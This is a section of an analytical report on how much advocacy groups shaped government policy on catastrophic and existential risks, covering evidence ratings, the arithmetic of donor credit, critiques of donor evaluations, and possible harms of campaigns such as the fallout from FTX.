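In the table, "documented" means an official record, or a source with no stake in the group's success, connects the group's work to the result. "Plausible" means the group's access, timing or wording is consistent with a connection, but no independent source confirms it. "Only claimed" means the only evidence is a statement by the group, an ally or a donor.

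| Advocates | Result | Highest step reached | Evidence for their part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford researchers with Finland | Three proposals, none adopted | None | – |
| Westminster parliamentary group | Lords inquiry into extreme risks | Mention | Plausible; Rees's part is documented |
| Biodefense panel | US biodefense strategy, 2018 | Legal duty, then delivery of the strategy | Plausible |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Five-year horizon in the British risk assessment | Delivery | Plausible |
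| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Head of Resilience and directorate | Post | Plausible |
| Lobbyists for the 2022 US Act | Duties to assess and plan | Legal duty, partly delivered | Lobbying documented, effect plausible |
| Global Shield | Review of US continuity plans | Legal duty | Only claimed |
| Guarding Against Pandemics | $30 billion request to Congress | None | – |
| Guarding Against Pandemics and Open Philanthropy's political arm | Wider remit promised for a California research program | Mention | Documented |
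| Simon Institute | Two reports for the UN's disaster-risk office | Mention | Documented |
| Toby Ord and staff from two allied groups | "Existential" risk in the UN Secretary-General's 2021 plan | Mention | Only claimed |
| Brussels groups | DNA rules in the proposed Biotech Act | Mention | Plausible |
| ORCG | Chapter in an Argentine planning manual | Mention | Plausible |
| Donors to Pacific Forum | Unofficial US–China nuclear talks resumed | None, since governments did not take part | Plausible |
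| Boyd and Wilson in New Zealand | Registers and a commissioner, not secured by May 2026 | None | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Senate removed a ban on state AI laws | A law prevented | Plausible |

The evidence is strongest for small results. The UN office published the Simon Institute's work under its authors' names, and California's governor openly made a promise in return for the withdrawal of the tax measure. Many more people shape a law, so any one group's influence on it is plausible at best. The groups may have had more influence on the larger results than anyone can now show.

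No case yet shows that advocacy reduced the risk from a catastrophe, and none could be expected to. Suppose a measure halved the yearly chance of some catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The chance of avoiding it for 30 years would rise from about 97% to 98.5%, so 30 years without it would be almost no evidence that the measure had worked. Preparedness exercises are a better test. If the 2025 British pandemic exercise found fewer failures than the 2016 one, that would suggest better preparation, though it would not prove that an advocate had caused it.

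Governments can also undo policies they have put in place. The nearest comparison comes from cybersecurity, where the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, set up by Congress, made a long list of recommendations. Its successor project, CSC 2.0 (2025), found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the government had fully implemented had since lost that status. It blamed this partly on program cuts and the lack of stable leadership at key agencies. Similarly, in early 2025 President Trump dismissed every member of the National Advisory Council, which Congress had created to advise the head of FEMA, according to Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026).

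### How much credit a donor can take

Suppose a bill had a 30% chance of passing without a campaign and a 40% chance with one. A donor who funds the campaign is paying for a 10-percentage-point increase in the bill's chance of passing. If the donor funded ten such campaigns, on average four of the bills would pass instead of three, so the campaigns would produce one extra law.

If a donor's campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 40% and the bill passes, the donor can claim a quarter of the credit (10 divided by 40), provided the campaign did no harm. Claiming full credit for every success would count four laws for each one the campaign added.

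A law that nobody carries out is worth little, so the donor also has to allow for delivery. If each campaign costs $1 million, the results of ten campaigns look like this:

| Chance that the law is carried out | Extra laws carried out | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $10 million |
| 50% | 0.5 | $20 million |
| 20% | 0.2 | $50 million |

The donor's share of each law that officials carry out is still a quarter, but officials carry out fewer laws. At the lowest rate, following up can achieve much more than lobbying for a new bill. A second campaign that raised the chance of officials carrying out an existing law from 20% to 40% would add 0.2 of a working law, ten times as much as the first campaign. This is the best argument for Global Shield's early work on the 2022 Act, even though its donors have overstated the result.

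All of these figures depend on the 30% estimate of the bill's chance without the campaign, which nobody can observe. If that chance was 38%, the donor's share falls from a quarter to 5%. The same arithmetic can test advocates' own estimates. Sam Hilton's estimate of 67% for the Westminster group implies that its work tripled the chance of the two results together.

Two groups can also claim the same 10 points. If either campaign alone would have raised the chance to 40%, and the second added nothing, then each was unnecessary given the other. If the bill needed both, each can claim all 10 points, and their claims add up to 20. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each group adds over every order in which they could have joined, which gives each group 5 points in both situations. One critic of the Simon Institute was unsure what the institute's Shapley value would be.

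The example also assumes that a defeated bill never passes later. An economist studied more than 800 state policies decided in close US referendums since 1900. He found that just under 80% of those that narrowly passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. A win therefore matters for far longer than the five years or so that effective altruists have often assumed, but many losing proposals eventually become policy too. He had much less evidence on Congress, where he found that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

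### Evaluations by donors

Founders Pledge tells donors that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has "a proven track record of influencing UK policy on extreme risks". As proof, it lists changes in AI, biosecurity and risk assessment that it says the Centre contributed to. It does not explain how it determined the Centre's role, quote an official who confirms it, or estimate what would have happened without the Centre. When it counts the money it raises, however, Founders Pledge tries to include only money that its recommended groups would not have received without its work.

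Founders Pledge also has ties to the Centre that could bias its judgment. It has funded the Centre, according to its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, and both groups have received money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy records two general grants to Founders Pledge totaling about $2.5 million, and Founders Pledge lists Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, among its supporters. The recommendation dates from 2023, before Open Philanthropy's large grant to the Centre, so that grant cannot explain it.

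It does not approve every group it has ties to. According to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, it reviewed the institute's plans and called them promising, but thought the institute's record was too short for a recommendation.

The institute was more open about uncertainty in its first-year review than Founders Pledge was on its page about the Centre. But the founders' evidence came mostly from people they had worked with. A Cambridge researcher, for example, said the founders' help had been instrumental in designing a workshop. Such testimony is good evidence that partners valued the institute, but much weaker evidence that it changed what a government did. The founders planned a more systematic assessment for later in 2022.

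There is no known independent study of how much any of these groups changed policy, though one may exist. Founders Pledge does not cite one in its case for the Centre. The closest equivalent in the wider field is the critical outside evaluation that the MacArthur Foundation paid for before it ended its nuclear work. Donors to the general groups have published nothing as blunt about their own programs.

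Teles and Schmitt consider judging advocacy a craft rather than a science, one that depends on knowing the politics and having the trust of the main players. They advise funders to support many different efforts, judge them together over a long period, and pay more attention to whether an organization can adapt than to whether one campaign worked. This approach suits catastrophe preparedness, where the chance to act may come once in a decade. By this standard, a donor would not be at fault for backing a good campaign that failed.

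Weak claims about policy influence are hard to challenge because the field is small, and the people with the knowledge and trust needed to assess them are mostly one another's colleagues, grantees or former staff. A group that achieves nothing can also use its long time horizon as an excuse.

Donors could get better evidence fairly cheaply by paying an outside researcher to interview officials in confidence, including some the group did not suggest. One percent of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant to the Centre, about $51,000, would probably pay for a small study. Officials might still play down the advice they took, but they could say which proposals they had been planning before the group got involved.

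### Costs and possible harm

Campaigns can also leave a cause worse off, and the clearest damage came from the collapse of FTX. Pandemic preparedness lost its best-funded lobbying group within weeks, and opponents used a link to Sam Bankman-Fried against a candidate as late as 2026. Biden still signed the catastrophic risk act six weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, though few members of Congress probably connected the act with FTX. Nobody has measured whether officials became warier of the remaining groups.

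The money spent on the failed California campaign could have paid for general advocacy by other groups. It was about 40 times the size of the grant that launched Global Shield.

New groups may also crowd out better ones. The Simon Institute's founders listed this among the ways they might do harm, along with confusing officials about important ideas and alienating allies. They thought harm unlikely, which fits the modest scale of the institute's work, and said that people who knew the UN were less worried about that work than people who did not.

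The 2022 Act carries a different risk. Teles and Schmitt warn that a small law can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem and exhaust the people who wanted more. Members of Congress can now point to a statute and a RAND report when asked about global catastrophes, though neither provides food stocks or money for exercises.

The timetable in the U.S. Code makes delay easy because it sets a deadline for the assessment but none for the annexes on feeding and sheltering people. FEMA must run its exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report within a year of the exercise, so neither deadline starts until someone writes the annex. The Act gives the department no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports.

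Advocates could use the same law to press for further changes. It requires the department to report what prevents it from assessing the risks properly and whether more money or powers would help, and to recommend legislation where appropriate. A sympathetic committee could use a full answer to draft a stronger bill. RAND's study is not an official statement of the department's views, so Congress can still ask the department for its own answer.
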